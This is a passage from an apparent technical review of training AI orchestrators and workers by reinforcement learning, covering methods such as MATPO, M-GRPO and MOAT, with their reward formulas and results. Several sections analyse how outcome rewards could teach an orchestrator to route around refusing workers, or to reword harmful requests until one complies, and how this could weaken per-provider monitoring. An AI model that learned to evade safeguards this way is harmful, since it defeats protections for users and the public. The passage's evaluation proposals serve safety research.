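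Contract terms are another possible obstacle. Providers have commonly barred customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models, though the wording varies by company and changes over time. Such a clause applies most clearly when one model learns to reproduce another's text. The Conductor uses its workers' answers only to calculate its reward, not as training text, and it is less clear whether that counts as using them to develop a model. The risk would be greater for a developer who co-trained open workers to imitate the closed ones.

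### Puppeteer and E3-Orch

Other researchers froze workers that they could have trained. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Puppeteer, a system whose orchestrator picks which agent acts next, based on the work so far, but writes no instructions. Each agent combines a model, a way of reasoning (such as criticizing or summarizing) and a set of tools. The reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for computation at every step, so the orchestrator also learns to stop calling agents that add little.

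Dang and colleagues tested one pool of workers that mixed closed models such as GPT-4 Turbo with large open ones, and another of open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built the orchestrator on a 70-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3.1, several times larger than any worker in the second pool. Training those small workers would have been feasible. They claim that a central orchestrator lets the system adapt and grow without extensive retraining.

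Training the orchestrator helped more when every agent ran on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The average score over four benchmarks rose from 0.507 to 0.615 during training in that setup. With the varied small pool, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and two of the four scores fell.

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) returns to written instructions. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks, assigns them to workers (called executors in the paper) and reads the results before setting the next goal. The orchestrator and the workers used in its training started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so cost again did not rule out co-training. Liu and colleagues update only the orchestrator and treat the workers as part of its environment, much as Moonshot does.

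Even a frozen worker can respond well to an instruction once and badly the next time. E3-Orch handles this with branching rollouts. The trainer goes back to a decision, keeps everything before it, tries an alternative and reruns the rest of the task, so it can compare alternatives from the same starting point.

The reward also allows for luck. It estimates the probability that a decision is better than one that failed every time in the same number of attempts. For a decision with *n* attempts and *k* successes:

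reward = 1 − B(*k* + 1, 2*n* − *k* + 2) ÷ B(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1)

where B is the beta function. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, and four successes in four attempts give 0.996. A plain success rate would be 1 in both cases, although four successes are stronger evidence. Decisions that never succeed get 0.5. Two further rewards favour lower cost and plans that the software can execute.

Replacing the branching rollouts with ordinary independent ones cut the average score from 14.2 to 10.0 on research tasks and from 52.3 to 48.8 on mathematics. So even with the workers frozen, credit assignment remains hard enough that a better method for the orchestrator alone raises scores.

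E3-Orch used its closed model, GPT-5-mini, only at test time. On GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use questions, the trained orchestrator scored 20.5 with Qwen workers and 45.7 with GPT-5-mini. The best competing system with GPT-5-mini scored 43.1, so the choice of worker mattered far more than the orchestration method. GPT-5-mini alone scored 26.5, higher than the trained orchestrator with Qwen workers.

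Training with cheap open workers and then switching to a closed one avoids API fees during training. It also shows how well a learned orchestrator works after its workers change. E3-Orch gives its orchestrator a short profile of each worker's abilities and costs, without the worker's name. This should make workers easier to replace than in the Conductor, which identifies them only by number. Adding a third worker improved E3-Orch's results but worsened those of MasRouter, a rival method.

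Keeping workers interchangeable is itself a reason not to train them, since a worker co-trained with one orchestrator might be less useful with another. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the orchestrator, training it to imitate expert examples, and they present freely swappable workers as an advantage of the design.

### Refusals and the outcome reward

An API-only worker keeps its inherited safety training while the orchestrator trains, because nobody outside the provider can alter its weights. An open-weight worker, such as a frozen Qwen model, offers less assurance because a later developer can retrain it. API-only workers also avoid the ambiguity in Kimi's Agent Swarm, where the orchestrator's new weights may end up running the workers after release.

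This protects each closed worker but not the whole system, which can carry out a request if just one worker complies. The Conductor can choose among seven workers from several developers, and nobody has published a comparison of which requests each one refuses as a worker.

The outcome reward trains the Conductor to find a worker that will answer. Suppose one worker wrongly refuses a harmless question about a disease. In a group of four attempts, two plans rely on that worker, end without an answer and earn 0.5 each, the same as for a wrong answer. The other two use a different worker and earn 1 each. The advantages are −1 for the first pair and +1 for the second, so the update makes the Conductor more likely to choose the second worker for similar questions. If both pairs had used the same worker with different instructions, training would have favoured the wording that got an answer.

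Users would want this for harmless questions, but the habit could extend to harmful requests, where the refusal was right. The strength of the pressure depends on the training questions, because the orchestrator adapts only when some attempts at a question are refused and others are not. The Conductor's training problems covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning, so refusals were probably rare and the pressure weak.

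Training puts the Conductor's own refusals at greater risk. If it declined to write a plan, the software would find no lists and the reward would be 0, lower than for a wrong answer. Sakana also trained it without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept it close to the original Qwen model. Researchers have measured a loss of refusals in search agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the Conductor's benchmarks don't test for it.

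Plans that span several providers also weaken each provider's safeguards. The Conductor's first worker receives the user's question along with its instruction, so it can refuse the whole request. Later workers see the earlier messages that the access list allows. If those workers belong to different providers, each provider can monitor only its own part of the plan.

No published study seems to have measured an orchestrator adapting to its workers' refusals, although the literature is growing fast and one may exist. The nearest evidence is about orchestrators adapting to workers' ordinary weaknesses. During E3-Orch's training, the share of calls that went to the cheaper, weaker worker rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems, but fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. Sakana's researchers found that GPT-5, as the final checker on some programming questions, broke the benchmark's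 strict format, and that plans succeeded when a smaller open model did the final check instead. Orchestrators clearly learn to avoid workers that lower their reward, and the update rule works the same way for refusals. Whether the effect carries over from harmless questions to harmful ones is still speculation.

Zhang describes an extreme form of this routing, in which an orchestrator sends nearly all its work to one worker that is only slightly better than average. If many of the training questions provoked refusals, the worker that refused least could become that worker.

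Developers could change the incentive by rewarding justified refusals, but the rewards described for these orchestrators do not include safety. The Conductor's ethics statement reports no foreseeable security problems beyond those of the field in general. Even *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), which presents its model as safe by design, describes an orchestrator reward based on task outcome and system efficiency.

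A worker's reasons for refusing could also become training data. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) let workers pause and ask the orchestrator for a clearer task, other tools or more steps, then train the orchestrator on those requests. Workers could raise safety objections in the same way, and the orchestrator might learn to drop the tasks they object to or to rephrase them, depending on what the trainer rewards.

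Measuring the effect would be fairly simple. A researcher could give the same harmful requests to an orchestrator before and after training, keep the workers fixed, and count how often the workers refuse. Sending all the instructions to a single worker would show how much of any change comes from the orchestrator's wording rather than its choice of worker. With API-only workers, both runs would have to use the same dated version of each model and finish before the provider retires it.

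## MATPO and WideSeek-R1: one set of weights for orchestrator and workers

Moonshot and Sakana left their workers' weights unchanged. Other researchers train a single model to be both the orchestrator and the workers, so training one role can also change the other. MATPO, a method from MiroMind AI, does this with a 14-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching the web. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the method from GRPO and compares it with training a single agent.

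### One model under two prompts

In MATPO, the system prompt determines which role the model plays. The orchestrator's prompt describes one tool, which sends a subtask to a worker. The worker's prompt describes tools for searching the web and reading pages.

For the suffrage question, the orchestrator might first write a subtask to find out when Norwegian women could vote in national elections. The worker returns a summary to the orchestrator, which then writes another subtask or the final answer. The orchestrator can make only one call per turn, so the workers run one after another, unlike Kimi's.

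The trainer collects eight such attempts at each question. GPT-4o-mini judges the final answer, and the reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus up to 0.1 for tool calls that work. The trainer turns the eight rewards into advantages as in GRPO, then copies each attempt's advantage to every worker in that attempt. It puts the text from both roles into one batch and updates the model on it, masking from the loss anything the model did not write in that context.

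| Text | In the orchestrator's context | In the worker's context |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | Trained | Masked |
| Worker's reasoning and search queries | Absent | Trained |
| Web pages | Absent | Masked |
| Worker's summary | Masked | Trained |
| Final answer | Trained | Absent |

With a frozen worker, the right-hand column would contain no trained text.

### Why the trainer can copy the reward

Mo and colleagues justify copying the advantage with a short derivation. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of everything in it, including the orchestrator's tokens, the workers' tokens and the web pages. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The web pages drop out, because changing the model's weights does not change what a search engine returns for a given query. That leaves:

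update direction = average over rollouts of reward × (sum over orchestrator tokens of ∇ log *p* + sum over worker tokens of ∇ log *p*)

*p* is the probability of a token in the context where the model wrote it, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. Both sums apply to the same weights, so the trainer adds them and makes one update. With separate policies, each sum would update a different model.

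The derivation shows that copying the reward moves the weights in the right direction on average, but copying doesn't make any single update less noisy. In the earlier example of four suffrage attempts, one worker gave a wrong date for Norway in an attempt that still succeeded. MATPO would give that worker's tokens an advantage of +1. It relies on averaging over many updates to remove the ambiguity that Moonshot avoided by freezing its workers.

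### MATPO's gain over a single agent

Mo and colleagues used MATPO to train the base version of Qwen3-14B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. They also trained a single agent with GRPO on the same data and tested both systems on three benchmarks. GAIA-text contains the 103 text-only questions from GAIA, WebWalkerQA tests whether a model can find information by navigating websites, and FRAMES contains questions that draw on several documents.

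In the first comparison, MATPO performed better by a relative average of 18.4%. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *MATPO-PR*, a later version of the project, and found a smaller gain, which works out at 7.3%.

| Benchmark | Single agent, 2025 | MATPO, 2025 | Single agent, 2026 | MATPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 32.16 | 42.60 | 33.89 | 36.89 |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.14 | 33.00 | 28.97 | 30.29 |
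| FRAMES | 56.22 | 63.64 | 57.34 | 62.14 |

On GAIA-text, the lead shrank from about eleven questions to three. *MATPO-PR* attributes the changed scores to changes in the search service. Training length may also matter. The repeat ran for 120 steps, but the project's original code page, *MATPO* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives 180. In the first experiment, the single agent got worse on GAIA-text and FRAMES after step 120 while MATPO kept improving, so a longer run would favour MATPO. Mo and colleagues think missing or noisy search results hurt the single agent more because MATPO could work around them by starting another subtask.

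*MATPO-PR* also tries to improve credit assignment. After each worker reports, the orchestrator tries to answer using the information it has so far, and the trainer rewards correct interim answers. This raised the three scores to 40.90, 33.09 and 64.20.

Mo and colleagues found that including the user's original question in the worker's prompt substantially improved accuracy. They did this to improve searches, but it could also help a worker recognize that its task is part of a harmful request. They also found that the orchestrator sometimes noticed an error in a worker's report but followed the report anyway. They suspect this happened because the software presented reports as user messages, which models learn to comply with.

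These experiments support using a trained team over a trained single agent, but none of them includes a frozen worker, so they can't show whether training the workers was worthwhile.

### WideSeek-R1 and the effect of more workers

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. Its system fills in large tables, for example one listing New Zealand's national parks with the founding year, area, island and regional councils of each. Qwen3-4B is used for both the orchestrator (called the lead agent in the paper) and the workers. The orchestrator can start up to ten workers at once in each of up to ten turns. It has no search tool, which keeps web pages out of its context.

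The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 20,000 table-filling tasks with reference answers, and mixed them with ordinary search questions. The main part of the reward is the item-level F1 score of the finished table. As in MATPO, every agent in a rollout receives the same advantage. However, if the final answer has a valid format, the trainer discards the text of any agent that ran out of context or turns, so that a worker that plainly failed does not get credit when the team succeeds.

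On WideSearch, also used to test Kimi's Agent Swarm, the item-level F1 scores were:

| Arrangement | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1 | 28.1 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 31.2 | 40.0 |

Adding workers raised the score by 11 to 12 points, whether or not the model had received this training. Training added 8 to 9 points to both the single-agent and multi-agent scores. But the trained multi-agent system used an average of 91 turns per task, compared with 7 for the trained single agent.

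The small model scored 40.0, nearly matching the 41.3 scored by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model working alone. The gap was larger when only fully correct rows counted, with the small model scoring 15.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 20.7. Each system produced a fully correct table only 0.4% of the time.

Training improved how well the system used a large team. With the original Qwen3-4B in both roles, the score rose as workers were added but fell at ten. After training, it kept rising up to ten. Xu and colleagues think conflicting reports from the workers overwhelmed the untrained orchestrator. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

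### Swapping the original model back in

Xu and colleagues also tested all four combinations of trained and original models in the two roles. The trained model raised the item-level score by a similar amount in either role alone, and using it in both was best. On the scores for complete rows and fully correct tables, the trained model helped more as a worker than as the orchestrator. They conclude that joint training is necessary for the best performance.

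The experiment shows only that the trained model is a better worker than the original, so freezing the workers would probably have left some performance unused. But Xu and colleagues swapped the models only at test time, so the trained orchestrator, which had learned to direct workers that were improving alongside it, had to direct the original model. They did not train an orchestrator with frozen Qwen3-4B workers from the start. Such an orchestrator might have learned to give simpler instructions and done better than the one they tested.

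The swaps also cannot show which role's training improved the worker, because the trained weights contain updates from both roles. Some of the worker's skill may come from training on text that the model wrote as the orchestrator.

### Scoring each worker separately

Xu and colleagues did not let workers start their own workers, because they found that this severely destabilized training. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, does allow it, within a depth limit. It trains a single model for all levels, so that each copy can solve its task directly or divide it further.

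Instead of copying the final reward to everyone, they score each agent on its own task:

reward = own success + λ × share of its direct subtasks that succeeded

The second term encourages useful delegation, and setting λ to zero removes that term. To compute an advantage, the trainer subtracts the average reward of the top-level orchestrators in the *other* attempts at the same question.

In the suffrage example, two of the four attempts succeed. With λ at zero, the baseline for a failed attempt is the average of the other three results, (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A worker that found the right date gets 1 − 0.67 = +0.33, and a worker with a wrong date gets −0.67. In a successful attempt, the baseline is 0.33, so correct reports get +0.67 and the wrong Norwegian date gets −0.33. Training reinforces all ten correct reports and discourages both wrong ones. Neither Moonshot's hypothetical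 co-training nor MATPO's copied reward would do this on these four attempts.

Gandhi and colleagues compared this with copying the orchestrator's reward, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in a game where agents craft items from ingredients. They also tested a weighted update that gives every level of agents the same total influence. Without the weighting, the workers' text can dominate training because workers usually outnumber the top-level orchestrator.

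| Reward for workers | Levels weighted equally | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Own success | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Copied from the orchestrator | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Scoring workers separately raised the success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, so the ambiguity that worried Moonshot does hurt performance, but it can be addressed without freezing the workers. Separate scoring is easier to do reliably in the game, because a program can check whether each worker made its item. In web research, GPT-5-mini had to judge the workers, and any mistakes it made would affect their training.

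On 50 web research questions, the recursive system answered 40% correctly and the trained single agent 24%. The recursive system was about 18 times slower on the questions both solved. Gandhi and colleagues did not train a version of their system with frozen workers. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes another shared-weight system, which divides credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for estimating each member's contribution to a group.

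### What sharing saves

Mo and colleagues prefer one model mainly for practical reasons. Training an orchestrator and *K* separate worker models would need *K* + 1 systems for generating text, with the work spread unevenly between them. MATPO needs only one such system and runs on existing training software. The researchers also wanted to know whether a model benefits from experience in several roles.

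Sharing one set of weights saves a lot of memory compared with training a second model, but much less compared with keeping a frozen copy. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the Conductor, fully training a second 14-billion-parameter model would take around 220 GB. A frozen copy needs about 28 GB for its weights at standard precision, plus working memory.

Freezing the workers in WideSeek-R1 could have saved little more than a tenth of the training time, because nearly 90% of each training step was spent generating rollouts, which frozen workers would still have to do. Training took about 3,000 hours on H100 GPUs in total, even for a 4-billion-parameter model.

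The evidence for transfer between roles is suggestive. In the crafting game, a worker's task is a smaller version of the orchestrator's, so practice in one role should help in the other. The recursive system learned faster than a single agent, and Gandhi and colleagues credit both the easier subtasks and the separate rewards. They acknowledge that many real tasks divide into parts that are less alike, such as coding and checking. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) examines the trade-offs of sharing weights in a more controlled way.

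MATPO and WideSeek-R1 both trained their workers without the collapse one might expect from Moonshot's argument. But their models are far smaller than Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot could still be right about its own system.

### When one role changes the other

Accuracy scores don't always show how training one role affects the other. A toy model shows how this effect could weaken a worker's refusals. Suppose each role's log-odds of refusing a harmful request are the sum of a number shared by both roles and a number specific to that role. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of refusal, and higher values mean refusal is more likely. If the shared number starts at 0, the worker's at 2 and the orchestrator's at 0, the worker initially refuses 88% of the time and the orchestrator 50%.

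Training rewards the orchestrator for delegating instead of refusing, and lowers both the shared number and the orchestrator's own number by 1. The orchestrator's refusal rate falls to 12%. The worker's refusal rate also falls, to 73%, although no update came from anything the worker wrote. A frozen worker would have stayed at 88%. In a real model, the two prompts may separate the roles more, and the worker's refusal rate could fall much less or even rise.

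In WideSeek-R1, the workers' influence on the orchestrator may be the larger concern. The training objective weights each agent in a rollout equally, and the trained system starts about 14 workers per task, so the orchestrator's own text counts for only about a fifteenth of the objective. If workers learn to always return something, the orchestrator may also become less likely to decline a task.

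The published objectives of MATPO, WideSeek-R1 and Recursive Agent Optimization contain no KL term to keep either role near its starting point. The influence of one role's training on the other could also be useful, and some researchers deliberately train one model as both attacker and defender to make it safer.

When the orchestrator and workers share weights, training also leaves no unchanged worker to compare against. If the system starts to carry out more harmful requests, the orchestrator may be wording them differently, or the workers may have become more compliant. A researcher who kept the original checkpoint could separate these explanations by repeating Xu and colleagues' four combinations with harmful requests. The researcher would need another training run, with all the worker text masked, to find out which role's updates had changed the workers.

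Nobody has reported such a test for these systems. MATPO's paper contains no safety measure, and Zhang's survey also marks safety as unaddressed in the MATPO row. *Recursive Agent Optimization* contains no safety measure either. Xu and colleagues warn that people could misuse groups of agents to collect data or spread misinformation on a large scale, and call for safeguards, but do not test refusals.

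The models also started with different amounts of safety training. MATPO started from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but has not had the later training that usually teaches refusals, so the model probably had little refusal behavior to lose. WideSeek-R1 and Recursive Agent Optimization started from models that had already received that later training.

Xu and colleagues noticed that, after training, their system sometimes gave a stock reply such as "I can't solve this problem", apparently because the offline copy of Wikipedia used in training lacked the answers to some questions. These replies had nothing to do with harm, so a refusal test would need to distinguish them from refusals of harmful requests. Otherwise, the model could appear more cautious when it had only learned to give up on some questions.

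## M-GRPO: orchestrator and workers trained as separate models

When the orchestrator and workers share weights, as in MATPO and WideSeek-R1, training one role can also change the other. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the two roles separate weights and train both. Their method, M-GRPO, extends GRPO to a multi-agent system that answers research questions. They also trained an orchestrator with frozen workers from the same starting point. The published work on Kimi, MATPO and WideSeek-R1 doesn't include this comparison.

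Hong and colleagues argue that planning and searching differ so much that a single set of weights limits how far each role can specialize. They did not test M-GRPO against a shared-weight version, but *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* later found that separate policies usually reach higher peak performance than shared ones.

### Two models on two clusters

Both models start as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The orchestrator has a tool for logic and mathematics problems, and it can pass subtasks to the worker, which searches the web and opens pages. The orchestrator can call the single worker model several times in a rollout.

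Each model trains on its own cluster of 32 H800 GPUs. The clusters don't need to exchange gradients, even though the worker's report affects the final answer, because the update splits into a separate sum for each role, as in MATPO's derivation. Each cluster can compute its own sum once it receives the reward.

During a rollout, the two models exchange only text. Afterwards, the orchestrator's cluster writes its rewards to a shared database, and the worker's cluster reads them to compute the worker's rewards.

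### Copying and dropping worker transcripts

Each rollout produces one orchestrator transcript but a varying number of worker transcripts, which makes it awkward to build training batches of a fixed size. M-GRPO therefore sets a target number of worker transcripts per rollout, *d*. The trainer randomly duplicates transcripts if a rollout has fewer than *d* and randomly drops some if it has more.

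Suppose *d* is 3, and three attempts at the suffrage question call the worker once, three times and five times.

| Worker calls | What the trainer does | Share of worker data before | Share after | Average weight of each transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds two copies | 11% | 33% | 3 |
| 3 | Keeps all three | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 5 | Drops two | 56% | 33% | 0.6 |

The total is still nine transcripts, but each attempt now has the same influence on the worker. This prevents an attempt with many redundant calls from dominating the worker's training. However, the copies add no information, so anything odd about the single transcript counts three times. The two dropped transcripts also took as much compute to generate as the ones the trainer kept. Weighting each transcript by *d* ÷ (number of calls in its attempt) would have the same average effect without discarding any.

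The trainer calculates the baseline after this step, so copying also changes the advantages. Say the single report earns 1, the next three earn 0.5 each and the last five earn 0. The average of the original nine rewards is 0.28, so training would reinforce the reports that earned 0.5. After copying and dropping, the average is 0.5, so those reports get an advantage of zero.

In the experiments, Hong and colleagues ran eight rollouts per question and set *d* to 8. They recommend choosing *d* so that about 99% of rollouts make no more than *d* worker calls, which means transcripts are rarely dropped and routinely copied. A rollout with one worker call would contribute the same transcript eight times. The published rule doesn't cover rollouts with no worker calls, which have no transcript to copy.

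The aligned version reached higher training rewards than an earlier implementation without alignment. But the earlier implementation also trained on text from outdated versions of the models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of copying and dropping.

### A separate reward for the worker

The orchestrator's reward is 0.1 for a valid format plus 0.9 for a correct final answer. The worker has a different one:

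worker's reward = 0.1 × valid format + 0.4 × correct final answer + 0.5 × grade for its own subtask

Another language model gives the grade. For either role, an invalid format reduces the whole reward to zero.

The earlier example of four suffrage attempts, with three reports each, shows what the grade adds. Suppose every report has a valid format, and the grader gives 1 for a correct date and 0 for a wrong one.

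| Worker's report | Number of reports | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date, correct final answer | 5 | 1.0 | +1.04 |
| Wrong date, correct final answer | 1 | 0.5 | −0.79 |
| Correct date, wrong final answer | 5 | 0.6 | −0.43 |
| Wrong date, wrong final answer | 1 | 0.1 | −2.26 |

Correct reports now have an average advantage of +0.30 and wrong reports have −1.52, whereas both averages were zero under a copied outcome reward. The grade therefore removes much of the ambiguity that led Moonshot to freeze Kimi's workers, but training still discourages the five correct reports in failed attempts.

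Hong and colleagues call the balance between the 0.4 and 0.5 weights crucial. They argue that weighting the final answer more heavily makes the worker's updates noisier, and that weighting the grade more heavily lets the worker earn high grades without helping the system. This is plausible, but they report no runs with other weights.

### Co-trained and frozen workers compared

In the first stage of training, the models practised on simple questions until they reliably produced valid output. The second stage used harder questions that the untrained system usually got wrong. For the comparison, Hong and colleagues froze the worker at the start of the second stage and continued to train the orchestrator with ordinary GRPO. The orchestrator could adapt to its frozen worker, unlike in WideSeek-R1, where the researchers swapped in the original model only at test time.

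Co-training did better throughout the second stage on all three benchmarks: GAIA, WebWalkerQA and XBench-DeepSearch, which tests search and fact-checking. The GAIA results cover only its text questions, according to a chart caption in The Decoder, a technology news site. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper shows the results only as curves, without a table of scores.

Each point on the curves averages three test runs, which reduces testing noise but does not show whether a second training run would produce the same gap. The frozen worker had also been through the first stage, so the experiment measures the value of further training for a worker that had already learned the format. The comparison uses equal numbers of training steps, although a co-training step updates two models instead of one.

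Even so, this is the most direct evidence so far that freezing workers can reduce performance. It also shows that two 30-billion-parameter models can be co-trained without collapse. But M-GRPO's worker received its own grade, so the result does not refute Moonshot's objection to training workers on the outcome reward alone. Kimi K2.5 is also more than 30 times larger than either M-GRPO model.

The paper's examples give little evidence about the effect of training the worker. In one, the system had to find where the clownfish from *Finding Nemo* had turned up as a non-native species in the United States. The untrained orchestrator's instruction was already fairly specific, asking for official records from before 2020 with postal codes. After training, the orchestrator told the worker that pet owners had released the fish, and the system found the right postal code. The orchestrator's wording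 improved, but this might also have happened with a frozen worker.

A single agent trained for comparison earned the lowest rewards, but it had a different warm-up phase. AQ-MedAI's *MrlX*, the project page for the underlying training framework, acknowledges a similar mismatch in an earlier version of the experiment. It also reports that training a model doctor together with a simulated patient produced higher rewards than training the doctor alone. That result is harder to interpret because the patient was changing too and may have become easier to interview. Testing both doctors on the same frozen patient would show whether training them together produced a better doctor.

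### Joint Alignment Tuning: one model at a time

A trainer can reduce the risk of instability by alternating between the two models, keeping one fixed while the other learns. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2025) uses a version of this called Joint Alignment Tuning, or MOAT.

In MOAT, the orchestrator writes a list of subgoals and the worker translates them into tool calls, such as calculations. Ordinary software runs the calls. Both models first learn from worked examples, then go through two rounds of alternating training.

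Each round begins with the worker fixed. The orchestrator writes 15 lists of subgoals for each task, and the trainer measures how likely the worker is to produce the correct tool calls after reading each one. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the correct tokens)

If the worker gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.25 it is 4, so lower perplexity is better. The trainer then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the list with the lowest perplexity more likely and the one with the highest less likely.

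Next, the orchestrator stays fixed while the worker writes tool calls for all 15 lists. A larger model checks the calls against a reference solution and corrects the failures. The trainer then fine-tunes the worker on the corrected set, so this half of the method uses imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

Zhu and colleagues tested MOAT on three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with Lumos, which trains the two roles independently, it raised the average score by 2.5 to 3.1 points on the kinds of task used in training, and by 1.3 to 4.4 points on new ones. They also left out parts of the method, using Llama-2-7B and two benchmarks of web tasks:

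| Training after the worked examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both models | 46.80 |
| Orchestrator only, worker frozen | 46.24 |
| Both models, without corrections to the worker's data | 45.80 |
| Worker only, orchestrator frozen | 44.17 |

Freezing the worker lowered the score by only about half a point, compared with 2.6 points for freezing the orchestrator. Training the worker on its own uncorrected output was worse than not training it further. These are small differences on two benchmarks with an old model, so half a point may be noise. But they suggest that most of the benefit can come from training the orchestrator, and that co-training the worker is worthwhile only with reliable feedback.

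### The claim that reward never falls

Zhu and colleagues claim that neither half of a round can lower the system's expected reward. If that is true, the expected reward must converge because it has an upper limit, but the claim depends on strong assumptions.

One assumption is that lower perplexity always means higher reward. Zhu and colleagues argue that the two are negatively correlated and then treat minimizing perplexity as equivalent to maximizing reward, which a correlation does not justify. Suppose a correct tool call has four tokens. After reading list A, the worker gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. After reading list B, it gives each of them 0.55. The perplexities are 1.62 for A and 1.82 for B, so training favours A. But if the worker always writes the most likely token, it writes the correct call after reading B. After reading A, it gets the last token wrong if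 any other token has a probability above 0.2.

The results also suggest that perplexity and accuracy are only loosely connected. With Mistral-7B as the base model, perplexity on question answering was only 0.7% lower than with Lumos, but accuracy on StrategyQA, one of the question sets, was 6.7 points higher.

The argument also assumes that each update achieves its aim. DPO learns from a limited sample and can overshoot, so an update could lower the reward on other tasks. Scores rose over the three rounds that Zhu and colleagues tested, with little gain in the third, which is encouraging but not a guarantee.

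### Sequential Agent Tuning

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAT*, also update one model at a time, but their guarantee allows for error. Their method, Sequential Agent Tuning, trains a team of three models without an orchestrator, updating them in turn during each stage. A KL limit, δ, restricts how far each model can move in a stage. Before updating the next model, the trainer re-estimates the advantages to account for the changes already made.

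Leaving out a term for sampling error, the guarantee is:

change in expected reward ≥ sum over models of (estimated gain − shift penalty − estimation bias)

shift penalty = 2γ ÷ (1 − γ)² × *A* × √(δ ÷ 2)

*A* is the largest possible advantage, and the discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The penalty covers the risk that changing one model leads the team into situations the estimate did not account for.

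The formula guarantees an improvement only if the gains exceed the deductions. Xie and colleagues also derive an upper limit of *A* ÷ (1 − γ) × √(2δ) on the gain from one update. With γ = 0.9, *A* = 1 and δ = 0.01, that limit is 1.4, while the shift penalty is 12.7. The penalty is γ ÷ (1 − γ) times the limit, here nine times, however small δ is. Discount factors in practice are usually well above 0.5, and for any value above 0.5 the penalty exceeds the greatest possible gain, so the formula can't rule out a fall in reward.

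Xie and colleagues report that steady improvement failed at a rate of 2.7% in the first stage for their standard team. The experiments are therefore better evidence of stability than the formula is. The accuracy results need more caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. Its main table lists a team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen models at 86.3% on the AIME24 mathematics test, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter model at 81.4%, but the text reports 70.3% for the same team.

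Another experiment replaced two of the team's three models with 8-billion-parameter versions and continued training. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 66.9, about the same as when the new team was trained from scratch (66.5), so co-trained models can be replaced without restarting training. But replacing one model with a larger one from a different family, Llama 3.1, lowered the average slightly.

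### Different rules for each role

Developers can give each role its own reward even when the roles share weights, as in Recursive Agent Optimization. With separate models, they can also choose a different learning rate, KL limit or starting model for each role. For example, they could keep the worker close to its original behaviour while letting the orchestrator change freely.

None of the three papers uses this freedom for safety, and none measures refusals. M-GRPO's published objective has no KL penalty for either model. In MOAT, DPO discourages the orchestrator from moving far from a reference copy, but nothing similar constrains the fine-tuning of the worker, which chooses the tool calls. Sequential Agent Tuning limits how far every model moves, but only from its latest version, as the penalty in Kimi K2.5's training does.

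M-GRPO's separate grade could even increase the pressure on a worker to comply with harmful requests. The grader scores how well the worker carried out its subtask, so it would probably give a refusal 0. Even if the final answer were wrong, a worker that complied well would receive a total reward of 0.6, while one that refused in a valid format would receive 0.1.

A developer could use the same grade to protect refusals. If the grader gave 1 for a justified refusal and 0 for harmful compliance, refusing would earn at least 0.6 and complying at most 0.5. The orchestrator's reward would need a similar change, or the orchestrator would still gain by rewording harmful subtasks until the worker accepted them.

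Separate weights also make changes in refusals easier to trace than in WideSeek-R1. Comparing the worker's responses to the same harmful instructions before and after training would show how its own updates changed its refusals, without another training run.

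## Dr. MAS and a later comparison: when joint training is unstable and when it pays

Moonshot gave training instability as one of its two reasons for freezing Kimi's workers, but did not explain what causes it. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause to the way GRPO computes advantages. GRPO compares every agent's reward with a single baseline, which fits badly when some agents act mostly in successful rollouts and others mostly in failed ones. The paper proposes a small change to the formula. Later experiments found another cause of instability that this change does not fix, and raised doubts about whether joint training is worthwhile even when it is stable.

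### One baseline for every agent

With an outcome reward, all the agents in a rollout receive the same reward, but their average rewards across rollouts can differ because agents may act more often in some rollouts than in others. If a system calls its search agent mostly when a question is going badly, most of that agent's outputs belong to rollouts that fail, and its average reward is low even if it searches well. This problem doesn't arise in the suffrage example because every attempt used three workers, so the workers' average reward was 0.5, the same as the group's.

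Suppose a system attempts one question eight times and succeeds seven times. Each attempt has 25 steps, where a step is one output by one agent. Of the 200 total steps, a planning agent takes 180 and a search agent takes 20.

| Agent | Steps in successful rollouts | Steps in the failed rollout | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 171 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Search agent | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |
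| Both | 175 | 25 | 0.875 |

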